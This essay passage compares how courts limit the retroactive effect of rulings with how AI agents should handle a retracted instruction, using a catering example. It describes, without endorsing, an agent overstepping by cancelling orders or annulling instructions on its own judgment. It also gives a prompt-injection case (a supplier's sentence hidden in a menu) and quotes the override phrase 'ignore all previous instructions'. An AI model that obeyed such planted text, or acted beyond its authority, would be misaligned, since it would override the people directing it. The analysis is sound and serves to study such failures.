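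In February 2026, the High Court found in *R (Ammori) v SSHD* (2026) that the government had unlawfully banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation. By then, police had arrested more than 2,000 people at protests after the ban, most for holding signs supporting the group. Those arrests depended on the ban, so a quashing that reached back to 2025 would have put any resulting charges in doubt. The order that followed, *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), quashed the ban but stayed the quashing until the government's appeal. In June, the Court of Appeal (2026) allowed the appeal and set the quashing aside. A stay is an older tool than a suspension under the Act of 2022. It guards against the possibility that the first court was wrong, whereas a court that orders a suspension accepts that the measure was unlawful and keeps it in effect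 anyway.

The next test may be a case about gene-edited crops. On 4 June 2026, the High Court found that regulations easing the rules for these crops in England were unlawful, but it left the remedy open (Osborne Clarke, *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, 2026). *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported in October that the parties would return to court the following month. A court must now weigh the reliance of people such as breeders who invested under the lighter rules, while the organic farmers and exporters who need to know which products are gene-edited have an interest in the regulations ending quickly.

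### How American courts turned against forward-only rulings

The U.S. Supreme Court approved forward-only rulings in *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst Oil & Refining* (1932), then spent decades retreating from them. A shipper in Montana had paid freight rates that the state's railroad commission had approved but later found too high. Under an earlier decision of the Montana Supreme Court, shippers could recover the excess. The Montana court now agreed with the railroad that this decision was wrong, but still applied it to this case, so the railroad had to repay the excess. The new rule would apply only to future shipments.

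The railroad argued that this was unconstitutional. Justice Benjamin Cardozo replied for a unanimous Court that the federal Constitution leaves the matter to the states. A state may decide that an old precedent still governs the rights of shippers and carriers who dealt with each other under it.

*Linkletter v. Walker* (1965) brought the technique into federal constitutional law. Police in Louisiana had searched Victor Linkletter's home and business without a warrant, and a court convicted him of burglary in 1959. Two years later, in *Mapp v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court barred state courts from using illegally obtained evidence. Linkletter's conviction was already final by then, and the Court refused to apply *Mapp* to it. The judges considered the purpose of the new rule, how far the states had relied on the old one, and how retroactivity would affect the courts. *Mapp* was meant to deter illegal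 searches, and freeing Linkletter could not deter a search that had already happened. Reopening thousands of old trials would also have been a heavy burden, since witnesses die and evidence disappears.

The Court soon applied these reasons to convictions that were not yet final. In 1966, it limited its new rules on police questioning, from *Miranda v. Arizona*, to trials that began after that decision, except for the four defendants whose cases it had chosen to hear. Other defendants whose appeals were still open could not benefit from the rules. Justice Harlan compared this practice to picking one fish from the stream.

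In *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), the Court adopted Harlan's view. The prosecutor had removed four of the five Black candidates from the jury of Randall Griffith, who was Black. While his case was still open, the Court made it easier to challenge such removals. It then held in *Griffith* that the new rule applied to him and to every other defendant whose conviction was not yet final. The Court reasoned that its job is to decide cases, so once it has announced a rule, it should not decide the next case under a different one. It also reasoned that defendants in the same position should be treated alike.

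*Harper* (1993) extended this reasoning to civil cases. Virginia had taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of its own retirees, and in 1989 the Supreme Court found a similar tax in Michigan unlawful. Virginia's courts refused refunds for earlier years because the state had relied on the old law. The Supreme Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, courts must apply that rule in every other open case. State courts may still follow *Sunburst* when they interpret their own state's law, but not when they interpret federal law.

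Since *Teague v. Lane* (1989), a separate test has applied to final convictions. New rules of procedure generally do not reopen them, so Linkletter would still lose today. Substantive rules do apply to final convictions, as the Court held in *Montgomery* (2016). Henry Montgomery was 17 when he killed a deputy sheriff in Louisiana in 1963, and he received a mandatory sentence of life without parole. The state argued that the Court's 2012 ban on such sentences for juveniles did not affect old ones, but the Court reasoned that time cannot make a punishment lawful if the state never had power to impose it. Louisiana could comply by considering Montgomery for parole, without holding a new trial or sentencing. He left prison in 2021 at 75.

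American courts thus moved from asking how much disruption a ruling would cause to asking whether the case is still open and what kind of rule is at stake. The newer questions are easier to answer in advance, but under them a court can limit disruption only by narrowing the remedy or avoiding the ruling altogether.

### Reliance, public money and time to legislate

Legal certainty is a persuasive reason to limit a ruling's retroactive effect when the people who relied on a rule had no part in making it. The Montana shippers had followed a precedent of the state's highest court. The employers in *Defrenne* had a weaker claim, because the treaty had required equal pay since 1957, but the Commission's inaction made their mistake understandable. A government that relies on its own unlawful tax has the weakest claim, since it could have checked its powers before collecting the money.

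Those who defend the government usually reply that the public pays for refunds through higher taxes or worse services. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the people who paid the unlawful tax should bear the loss instead. The European Court of Justice therefore refuses to limit a ruling merely because it would be expensive. If cost were enough, governments that committed the largest violations would be the safest from having to repay. The American tariff refunds suggest that a wealthy state can return enormous sums when it has to. A town that depends on its property tax is less able to do so, and the German court had better grounds for protecting local budgets in 2018 than there usually are for protecting a national treasury.

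A legislature's need for time to pass a new law is a reason to delay a ruling, but not to make it forward-only. Once the new law has passed, there must be some other reason to keep payments made under the old rule. Courts may also overestimate how much time a legislature needs. The British parliament replaced the asset-freezing orders within days, although it had to rush the bill through with little scrutiny. The minister who presented the Act of 2022 to the House of Lords argued that suspension would let officials prepare a proper replacement before the old rule fell. That argument is good where a gap would hurt people, as it would have hurt the children in Kent, but poor where the gap would only free people from an unlawful burden for a few months.

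### Winning without a remedy

The civil liberties group Liberty (2022) argued against forward-only orders while parliament was debating the British bill, because they could deny proper redress to people affected by an unlawful decision. Liberty accepted that courts often just declare a decision unlawful and leave the rest to the authority, so its complaint is about orders that actively confirm the decision's past effects.

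The British wording makes that a serious problem in criminal cases. In *Boddington*, the smoker could defend himself by arguing that the railway byelaw was invalid. If another court had already quashed the byelaw by a forward-only order, the magistrates would have had to treat it as valid when he lit the cigarette. He would have had no defence, even though a court had found the byelaw unlawful. A judge can prevent this by attaching a condition that nobody may be punished under the old rule, but only if someone thinks of it when the order is made.

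Defenders of forward-only rulings reply that a court can exempt the claimant, as one did for Defrenne. The Canadian court also exempted G, even though it only delayed its ruling. An exemption rewards the claimant and so keeps the incentive to sue. It does less for people who had good reason not to sue. Many of the women who worked alongside Defrenne could not have known before 1976 that the treaty gave them a claim, and they lost years of pay by not making one. A court should at least exempt people who have already made a claim. For punishments that is too little, because the state has no reliance worth protecting in keeping someone in prison.

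### Betting on an unlawful tax

If courts let the state keep what it collected before a ruling, a legislature can profit from a tax that it expects a court to strike down. Suppose a tax raises 100 million a year, the state's lawyers put the chance that a court will strike it down at 80%, and the case takes four years. If the state must refund everything when it loses, it can expect to keep a fifth of the 400 million, or 80 million. With a forward-only ruling, it keeps all 400 million even if it loses.

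Florida taxed alcoholic drinks at a lower rate if they were made from crops that grow in the state. After the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar preference in Hawaii in 1984, Florida reworded its law but kept most of the advantage for local products. Florida's highest court struck down the new version too, but it refused refunds because the state had collected the tax in good faith. In *McKesson v. Division of Alcoholic Beverages and Tobacco* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the refusal. After the Hawaii ruling, Florida had little basis for claiming surprise, and it had to return the excess tax or undo the discrimination in some other way.

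The best reply to the objection, also drawn from this case, is that a court with the power to limit the retroactive effect of its rulings can refuse to do so when the legislature had fair warning, as the good-faith test in EU law requires. This removes the incentive to gamble when a precedent is clear. Where the law is unsettled, a legislature can still gamble, and judges are often reluctant to accuse it of bad faith. The risk would be smaller if courts made the state show why it believed the tax was lawful when it passed it, instead of presuming good faith.

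### Judges who choose dates

A legislature usually picks the date from which a statute applies, while a judgment traditionally states what the law is. A court that makes a rule apply from next January seems to be doing the legislature's work. This worried the majority in *Griffith*, and Justice Antonin Scalia pressed the point further in *Harper*. He thought judges would overturn precedents more readily if they didn't have to apply their new rulings to past events.

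Kelsen would not have been troubled by the comparison, because he regarded annulment as legislation in reverse whatever date the court chose. On his view, a court that annuls a law from the beginning has also picked a date. A more practical reply is that legislatures and treaty-makers have expressly given several courts this power, so a British judge who suspends an order is applying an Act of Parliament. Neither reply helps much in the United States, where judges have no such text to rely on. The second also does not apply to the German court before 1970 or the European court in *Defrenne*.

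Scalia's fear also accounts for only one of the incentives judges face. If every ruling must be fully retroactive, a judge may uphold a bad law to avoid the consequences of striking it down. It is difficult to say which effect is larger, because nobody can observe how judges would have ruled under the opposite regime.

The objection is stronger against some dates than others. When a court allows three weeks to move children out of hotels, or the time needed to translate a province's statutes, the date follows from a task that the court can inspect and supervise. The German ruling on interest is harder to defend that way. The rate was equally unconstitutional in December 2018 and January 2019, and the judges drew the line between the two months mainly to contain the cost, as a budget committee might.

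## Which model fits a retracted instruction to an AI

People also retract instructions to AI agents, usually more briefly than a court would. Suppose that on Monday an office manager asks an AI agent to arrange lunch for thirty people on Friday, and adds a general rule that all catering must be ordered from one supplier, Marlow. The agent orders Friday's lunch from Marlow for 600 and has until Thursday noon to confirm or cancel. It also saves the rule in memory for later conversations and passes it to a second agent, which is planning a conference. Marlow does not deliver breakfast, so the second agent moves the start of the conference from nine to eleven. On Wednesday the manager writes "disregard that".

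The manager is the agents' *principal*, the person whose instructions they are meant to follow. Neither the developers' documents nor the experiments discussed below use the legal distinction between ex nunc and ex tunc, so the comparison is an analogy and has to be justified separately. In the last column of the table, the manager has added "from next Monday".

| | Ex nunc | Ex tunc | Pro futuro |
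|---|---|---|---|
| New orders | Any supplier from Wednesday | Any supplier from Wednesday | Marlow until Sunday, then any supplier |
| Friday's lunch | Stands, or needs a new reason before the agent confirms it | The choice of Marlow has lost its basis | Stands |
| Second agent | Stops using the rule; the conference still starts at eleven | Stops using the rule; the later start has lost its basis | Uses the rule until Sunday |
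| Saved note | Ended on Wednesday | Never valid | Ends on Sunday |
| Monday's order | Followed a valid rule | Had no valid rule behind it | Followed a valid rule |

The first row is the same for ex nunc and ex tunc, so someone who checks only the agent's next order cannot tell which one the agent has adopted. The second row contains the old ambiguity in "from now". On the saving reading, Monday's rule still governs Monday's order, so the agent confirms that order on Thursday. On the cut-off reading, the agent may take no further step based on the rule, including confirming the order.

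The lunch is an easier case than it appears in the table. The manager asked for it separately, and without the rule the agent could still have chosen Marlow. Removing a restriction, even from the start, does not make it wrong to have followed it. The result would be different if the manager had withdrawn a permission, such as permission to spend 600, because removing that from the start would leave the order unauthorized.

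### Three reasons for taking it back

If the manager changed their mind, perhaps after a colleague recommended a cheaper caterer, the retraction fits repeal. On Monday the manager wanted Marlow and said so, and the agent was right to comply. A reviewer who later marked Monday's order as an error would be faulting the agent for following a valid instruction. The second agent should stop applying the rule, but the repeal is no reason to regret work done while the rule applied.

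The instruction may instead have come from someone who wasn't entitled to give it. Suppose a Marlow salesperson hid the sentence in a menu that the manager pasted into the conversation, or an employee from another department sent it from the manager's computer. This fits nullity, because there was no instruction to repeal. The agent should stop relying on the sentence as soon as it learns where it came from, even if the manager never writes "disregard that". The choice of Marlow, the later start and the saved note have all lost their basis.

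The forged instruction had no authority even on Monday, but whether the agent was at fault for following it depends on what the agent knew or could have noticed then. The agent did nothing wrong if the forgery was good and nothing looked odd, but it should have asked if the sentence appeared at the bottom of a price list.

Mistake is harder, because the manager did give the instruction and had the authority to give it. Suppose the manager meant Barlow but typed Marlow. Treating the retraction as a repeal would leave too much in place, because the second agent would only stop applying the rule. The conference would still start at eleven, even though the agent moved it for a reason that never reflected what anyone wanted. Treating the instruction as a nullity for every purpose would go too far, since it would make Monday's reasonable order unauthorised.

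The best answer is to withdraw conclusions that rest on the mistaken instruction alone, and to judge the agent's past conduct by what it knew at the time. Governatori and Rotolo's method of tracing dependent conclusions identifies which conclusions to withdraw. If the venue is also closed until half past ten, the later start has independent support and can stay.

The reason for the retraction also affects what the agent may infer about the manager. The agent might have concluded from Monday's rule that the manager likes Marlow's food. If the manager has since changed their mind, the rule is still evidence of what they preferred on Monday, which may help when Barlow is fully booked. If the rule was a typing error, it isn't evidence of that preference. If it was forged, it is evidence about Marlow rather than the manager. An agent that deletes the rule but keeps the preference it inferred may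 go on choosing Marlow.

A mistake can also come from a false belief rather than a slip. The manager might have meant Marlow but wrongly believed that the company had a discount there. That is closer to a change of mind, because the instruction matched what the manager intended. But the agent should still drop any belief about a discount that it took from the instruction, along with any budget that assumed the discount. How much the agent should remove therefore depends on the particular conclusions it drew, as well as on whether the instruction is labelled a mistake.

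### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's rules come first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with a higher one, if a later message at the same level supersedes it, or if the model suspects it is mistaken. Quoted text and web pages have no authority by default.

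These categories come close to the three reasons for retraction, but for all of them the prescribed consequence is that the model should typically ignore the instruction. This settles what the model does next, but not whether the conference should move back to nine.

A retraction also needs authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives only hints, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints, because a user cannot repeal a developer's rule. Likewise, if the company had built the exclusive arrangement with Marlow into the ordering system, the manager's "disregard that" might have no effect. A retraction hidden in a rival caterer's brochure might also have no effect.

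Under the 2025 version, a model's own messages carry no authority. If the same holds for notes it saves, the agent's note only records that the manager once gave a rule, and it cannot keep the rule in force after the manager withdraws it. But OpenAI warns that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know which parts the model can still access. A saved rule could therefore remain available to the model after the message withdrawing it has been dropped.

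OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since October 2025, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest text with the previous version and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new text adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. So if the manager had withdrawn permission to use Marlow, the first agent could not leave the second one to place the orders.

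Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also has a subsection on context, which explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adapting to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. On this advice, a model should treat a saved note about Marlow as evidence of what the manager wants, but follow the manager's request if it differs.

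KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the Model Spec describes how models should behave, and that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use do not yet fully do so.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight when aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is a strong reason not to resist a retraction. Claude should also examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. Claude should therefore check "disregard that" more carefully when the instruction cancels a spending limit than when it cancels permission to spend.

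The constitution also says that if an AI agent relays an approval it could not itself give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. The second agent in the catering case likewise received a report of what the manager wanted, not an instruction on the first agent's own authority. That report went out of date on Wednesday.

### Stopping and undoing

An ex tunc default is risky because an agent that treats Monday's rule as never having existed may try to restore the world to how it would have been. It might cancel the lunch on Wednesday night, move the conference back to nine and write to every speaker. This would leave thirty colleagues without lunch and confuse the speakers, when the manager only wanted more choice next month.

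It is a mistake to treat the loss of a reason for an action as an instruction to reverse the action. Courts distinguish the two when they hold a tax void but refuse refunds. For an agent, undoing something is a new action with its own downsides, and it needs authority like any other. The 2025 Model Spec requires an agent to stay within an agreed scope even when a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. Cancelling an order without being asked would often be such a step.

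An ex nunc default has the opposite danger. The first agent stops choosing Marlow, but the second doesn't know about the retraction and continues to book Marlow for the conference. It may also have hired a third agent to design the menus. Each task looks legitimate by itself because each agent is following the instruction it received.

The 2025 Model Spec partly addresses retracted instructions by requiring an agent that delegates work to make sure that the agents below it, and any they use in turn, respect later changes, including requests to stop. This applies whether the retraction is ex nunc or ex tunc, because even a repeal that leaves the past intact has to reach everyone who would otherwise keep applying the rule. An agent therefore needs to record where it sends an instruction when it sends it, since it may be unable to reconstruct the list later.

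When a manager says "disregard that" without explanation, a sensible default is for the agent to stop using the rule at once, pass the retraction on, hold back further steps that depend only on the rule, and leave completed work alone. The agent then tells the manager what still depends on the rule. In the catering case, it could do this in a single message, saying that Friday's lunch from Marlow is still booked and can be cancelled free of charge until Thursday noon, and that the conference now starts at eleven because Marlow does not serve breakfast. The message would also ask whether either should change.

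This default treats finished work as ex nunc repeal would, and looks for conclusions that depended on the rule as ex tunc annulment would. The agent also doesn't have to guess why the manager retracted the rule before it acts. If the manager explains that the rule was a typing error, the agent already knows which conclusions to revisit, and it can leave them alone if the manager changed their mind.

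Holding back can do harm, however. If the manager does not answer by Thursday noon, the order may lapse, which has the same effect as cancelling it. The agent should consider what still holds without the rule. The manager still wants lunch on Friday and never objected to Marlow, so confirming is the better guess. If the manager had instead withdrawn permission to spend, letting the order lapse would be better, even though someone would then have to buy sandwiches.

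The agent can also make this choice easier on Monday. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, agents should favour actions that are easy to reverse, and should record what they have done and how to reverse it. Mowshowitz reports that in the new version, OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can override it. If a user overrides it to make an agent faster, a later "disregard that" will probably undo less of the agent's work.

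### May the agent decide that an instruction was null?

Even if the manager has not retracted an instruction, an agent might conclude by itself that the instruction is defective and treat it as though it had never been given. Kelsen's argument from competence is an objection to this. An agent with the power to declare instructions null would in effect follow only those it approved of, and the manager could no longer correct the agent's judgment by giving an instruction.

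The argument does not require an AI to obey blindly. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model may leave an instruction unapplied when it suspects a mistake, and should ask before taking a potentially costly step. This resembles diffuse review. If the manager typed Marlow but the attached contract names Barlow, the agent can point out the mismatch and hold the order. If the manager replies that Marlow is correct, the instruction applies.

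The agent oversteps if it orders from Barlow without asking, rewrites its note and tells the second agent that the manager chose Barlow. It has then annulled one instruction and enacted another. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Model Spec that makes a similar distinction. A model can raise considerations that might change a user's mind, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's choice as a decision already made.

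A forged instruction is different, because the competence argument concerns acts by someone with authority. Even Kelsen accepted in 1928 that anyone may disregard a decree from a person with no public authority. The agent may therefore ignore the sentence hidden in the menu without waiting for the manager to annul it. But an agent that wants to avoid an instruction could persuade itself that the instruction was forged. Clear evidence about the source should count for much more than dislike of the content, since a real manager can give a surprising order.

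An agent should also refuse an instruction to do something gravely wrong, even if the instruction is genuine and nobody has withdrawn it. Suppose the manager tells the agent to label dishes containing peanuts as nut-free because relabelling takes too long. The agent can refuse without calling the instruction null, because a higher rule can forbid carrying out a genuine instruction. OpenAI's rules against serious physical harm take precedence over anything a user writes, somewhat as Marshall placed the Constitution above acts of Congress.

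A narrow duty to refuse grave wrongs also answers the most troubling objection to Kelsen's theory, that no court was left to annul the Austrian ordinances of 1933, because the duty still works when no honest principal is available. It works best if the developers state the forbidden wrongs in advance and those wrongs are obvious when they occur. The broader the list, and the more it depends on the agent's own reading of uncertain facts, the closer the duty comes to a general power to annul.

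Refusing is also safer than intervening. If an agent has misunderstood the recipe, people are still free to correct it after it declines to print the false labels, but not after it cancels the event and alerts the police. The 2025 Model Spec bars models from acting on their own as enforcers of law or morality. Under that restriction, a guest could still be hurt, since the manager could print the labels personally. Whether an agent should warn the guests depends on how far its judgment can be trusted, not on a theory of nullity.

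### Where the comparison with law breaks down

A constitutional court judges laws made by a legislature, so much of the legal debate concerns how far the court may go without taking over the legislature's job. That problem hardly arises for the manager, who both gives the rule and decides what happens to it. The manager can choose ex nunc, ex tunc or a different reach for each item in the table, without showing that the rule was defective.

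The manager can also answer questions. Judges who apply a saving clause have to presume what a long-dissolved parliament wanted for old debts, but an agent can ask whether to keep Friday's lunch and may have an answer within a minute. Detailed presumptions about how far a retraction reaches matter mainly when the manager is away, when the agent works faster than anyone can reply, or when there are so many small questions that the manager would stop reading them.

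The largest difference concerns reliance. Unlike a citizen who has relied on a law, an agent that spent all Tuesday comparing Marlow's menus has no loss that the manager must compensate, and the manager may discard the work. This removes one of the strongest arguments for making a retraction apply only from now on.

But other people rely on what agents do. Marlow may have bought the food, and a speaker may have booked a later train because the conference starts at eleven. Their interests support leaving completed acts alone, or at least asking before reversing them. These interests don't apply to the agent's memory, because nobody outside the company suffers if the agent treats the saved note as void from the start.

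The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is a closer comparison in this respect. In English and American law, a principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time. The revocation applies only from the time the agent has notice of it, so what the agent did with authority before then still binds the principal. Later deals may also bind the principal if the other party reasonably believed that the agent still had authority.

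The rule about notice is useful for the second agent. Suppose the manager writes "disregard that" at 10:00, the second agent places an order with Marlow at 10:05, and the first agent passes the message on at 10:10. The second agent did not disobey anyone, because the message had not yet reached it. If something went wrong, it was the ten-minute delay in passing the message on. "From now" means a slightly different time for each agent, depending on when it receives the message. Someone reading a log that records only when the manager sent the message would wrongly blame the second agent.

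Agency law also lets a principal *ratify* an act done without authority, and then generally treats the act as authorised from the start. The manager could do much the same after discovering the forged instruction, by deciding to accept the lunch from Marlow anyway. So even if an instruction was void from the start, what was done under it need not be cancelled.

Under the German Civil Code, revoking an agent's authority normally takes effect only from then on, but someone who misspoke when making a legal declaration can avoid it, which makes it void from the outset. They must usually compensate anyone who relied on its validity. An error about one's reasons is generally not enough to avoid a declaration. Typing Marlow for Barlow would therefore qualify, while wrongly expecting a discount usually would not. This supports treating the retraction of an instruction more like a change of mind when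 the user had a bad reason for it, and treating the instruction more like a nullity when it contained a slip.

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because it cannot owe duties to its principal or pay damages. The rules of agency law also deal mostly with contracts and third parties, and they offer little help with an inferred preference in an AI agent's memory.

### Do language models keep track of repealed rules?

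An agent can apply any of these models only if it notices that a rule has changed and works out what depends on it. The closest experimental evidence concerns legislation. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on how European Union acts affect one another. An AI model wrote the 1,127 multiple-choice questions from 880 pairs of linked documents dating from 1953 to 2025. The questions cover seven relations, such as one act repealing, correcting or extending the validity of another, with about 161 questions on each.

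Every model answered under three conditions: from memory alone, with the correct documents, and with documents the researchers had altered. Some alterations changed the date an act took effect, while others changed its scope or its rank relative to another act. They pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed models to discount material that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

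| Correct answers | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents | Repeal questions, correct documents | Repeal questions, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 88.8% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 98.8% | 7.1% |

The better models handled repeal very well when given the correct documents. When given altered ones, most did worse than guessing, which means the documents led them to wrong answers. The smaller Llama model was less misled than the two stronger ones. Altering only part of the material was enough to lower accuracy. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, answered about 36% of the questions correctly when the researchers altered a fifth of the material, and about 15% when they altered all of it.

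Molfetta and colleagues interpret this as too much deference to official-looking text, and suggest that stronger models are better at rationalising false authority. A more innocent explanation for part of the drop is that someone who only vaguely remembers an EU regulation would reasonably trust what looks like its full text. A model that ignored supplied documents whenever they contradicted its memory would miss every genuine repeal made after its training ended.

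In their own figures, six of the seven models, when given the correct documents, scored at least as well on implicit repeals, in which a new act displaces an old one without naming it, as on express ones. This gives little support to their description of implicit repeal as especially difficult. The result is mildly encouraging for everyday instructions, since people often replace an earlier request without saying they withdraw it.

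The result suggests that if the catering agent's saved note still presents the Marlow rule as current, the agent may trust the note and follow the rule. Correcting the note is probably safer than relying on the agent to remember Wednesday's message. This inference is tentative, because the researchers designed their alterations to mislead, whereas an old note is merely out of date. The models tested are also well behind the strongest ones now available, and the questions tested knowledge of law rather than how a model handles a user's change of instructions.

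OpenAI's tests are closer to the behaviour in question but less specific. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with the Model Spec as a whole, and found 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reported that newer models also respect the chain of command better. Some of the improvement is expected, because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI had trained the older models. The totals cover everything from honesty to violent content, so a model could reach 89% and still handle retractions badly.

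A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could give agents several versions of the catering case that differ only in the reason for the retraction, then score each row of the table separately. They would check whether the second agent heard of the change, whether anyone cancelled the lunch without being asked, and whether the agent mentioned that the conference had moved. An agent that only stopped ordering from Marlow would get the first row right in every version but might fail all the other rows.
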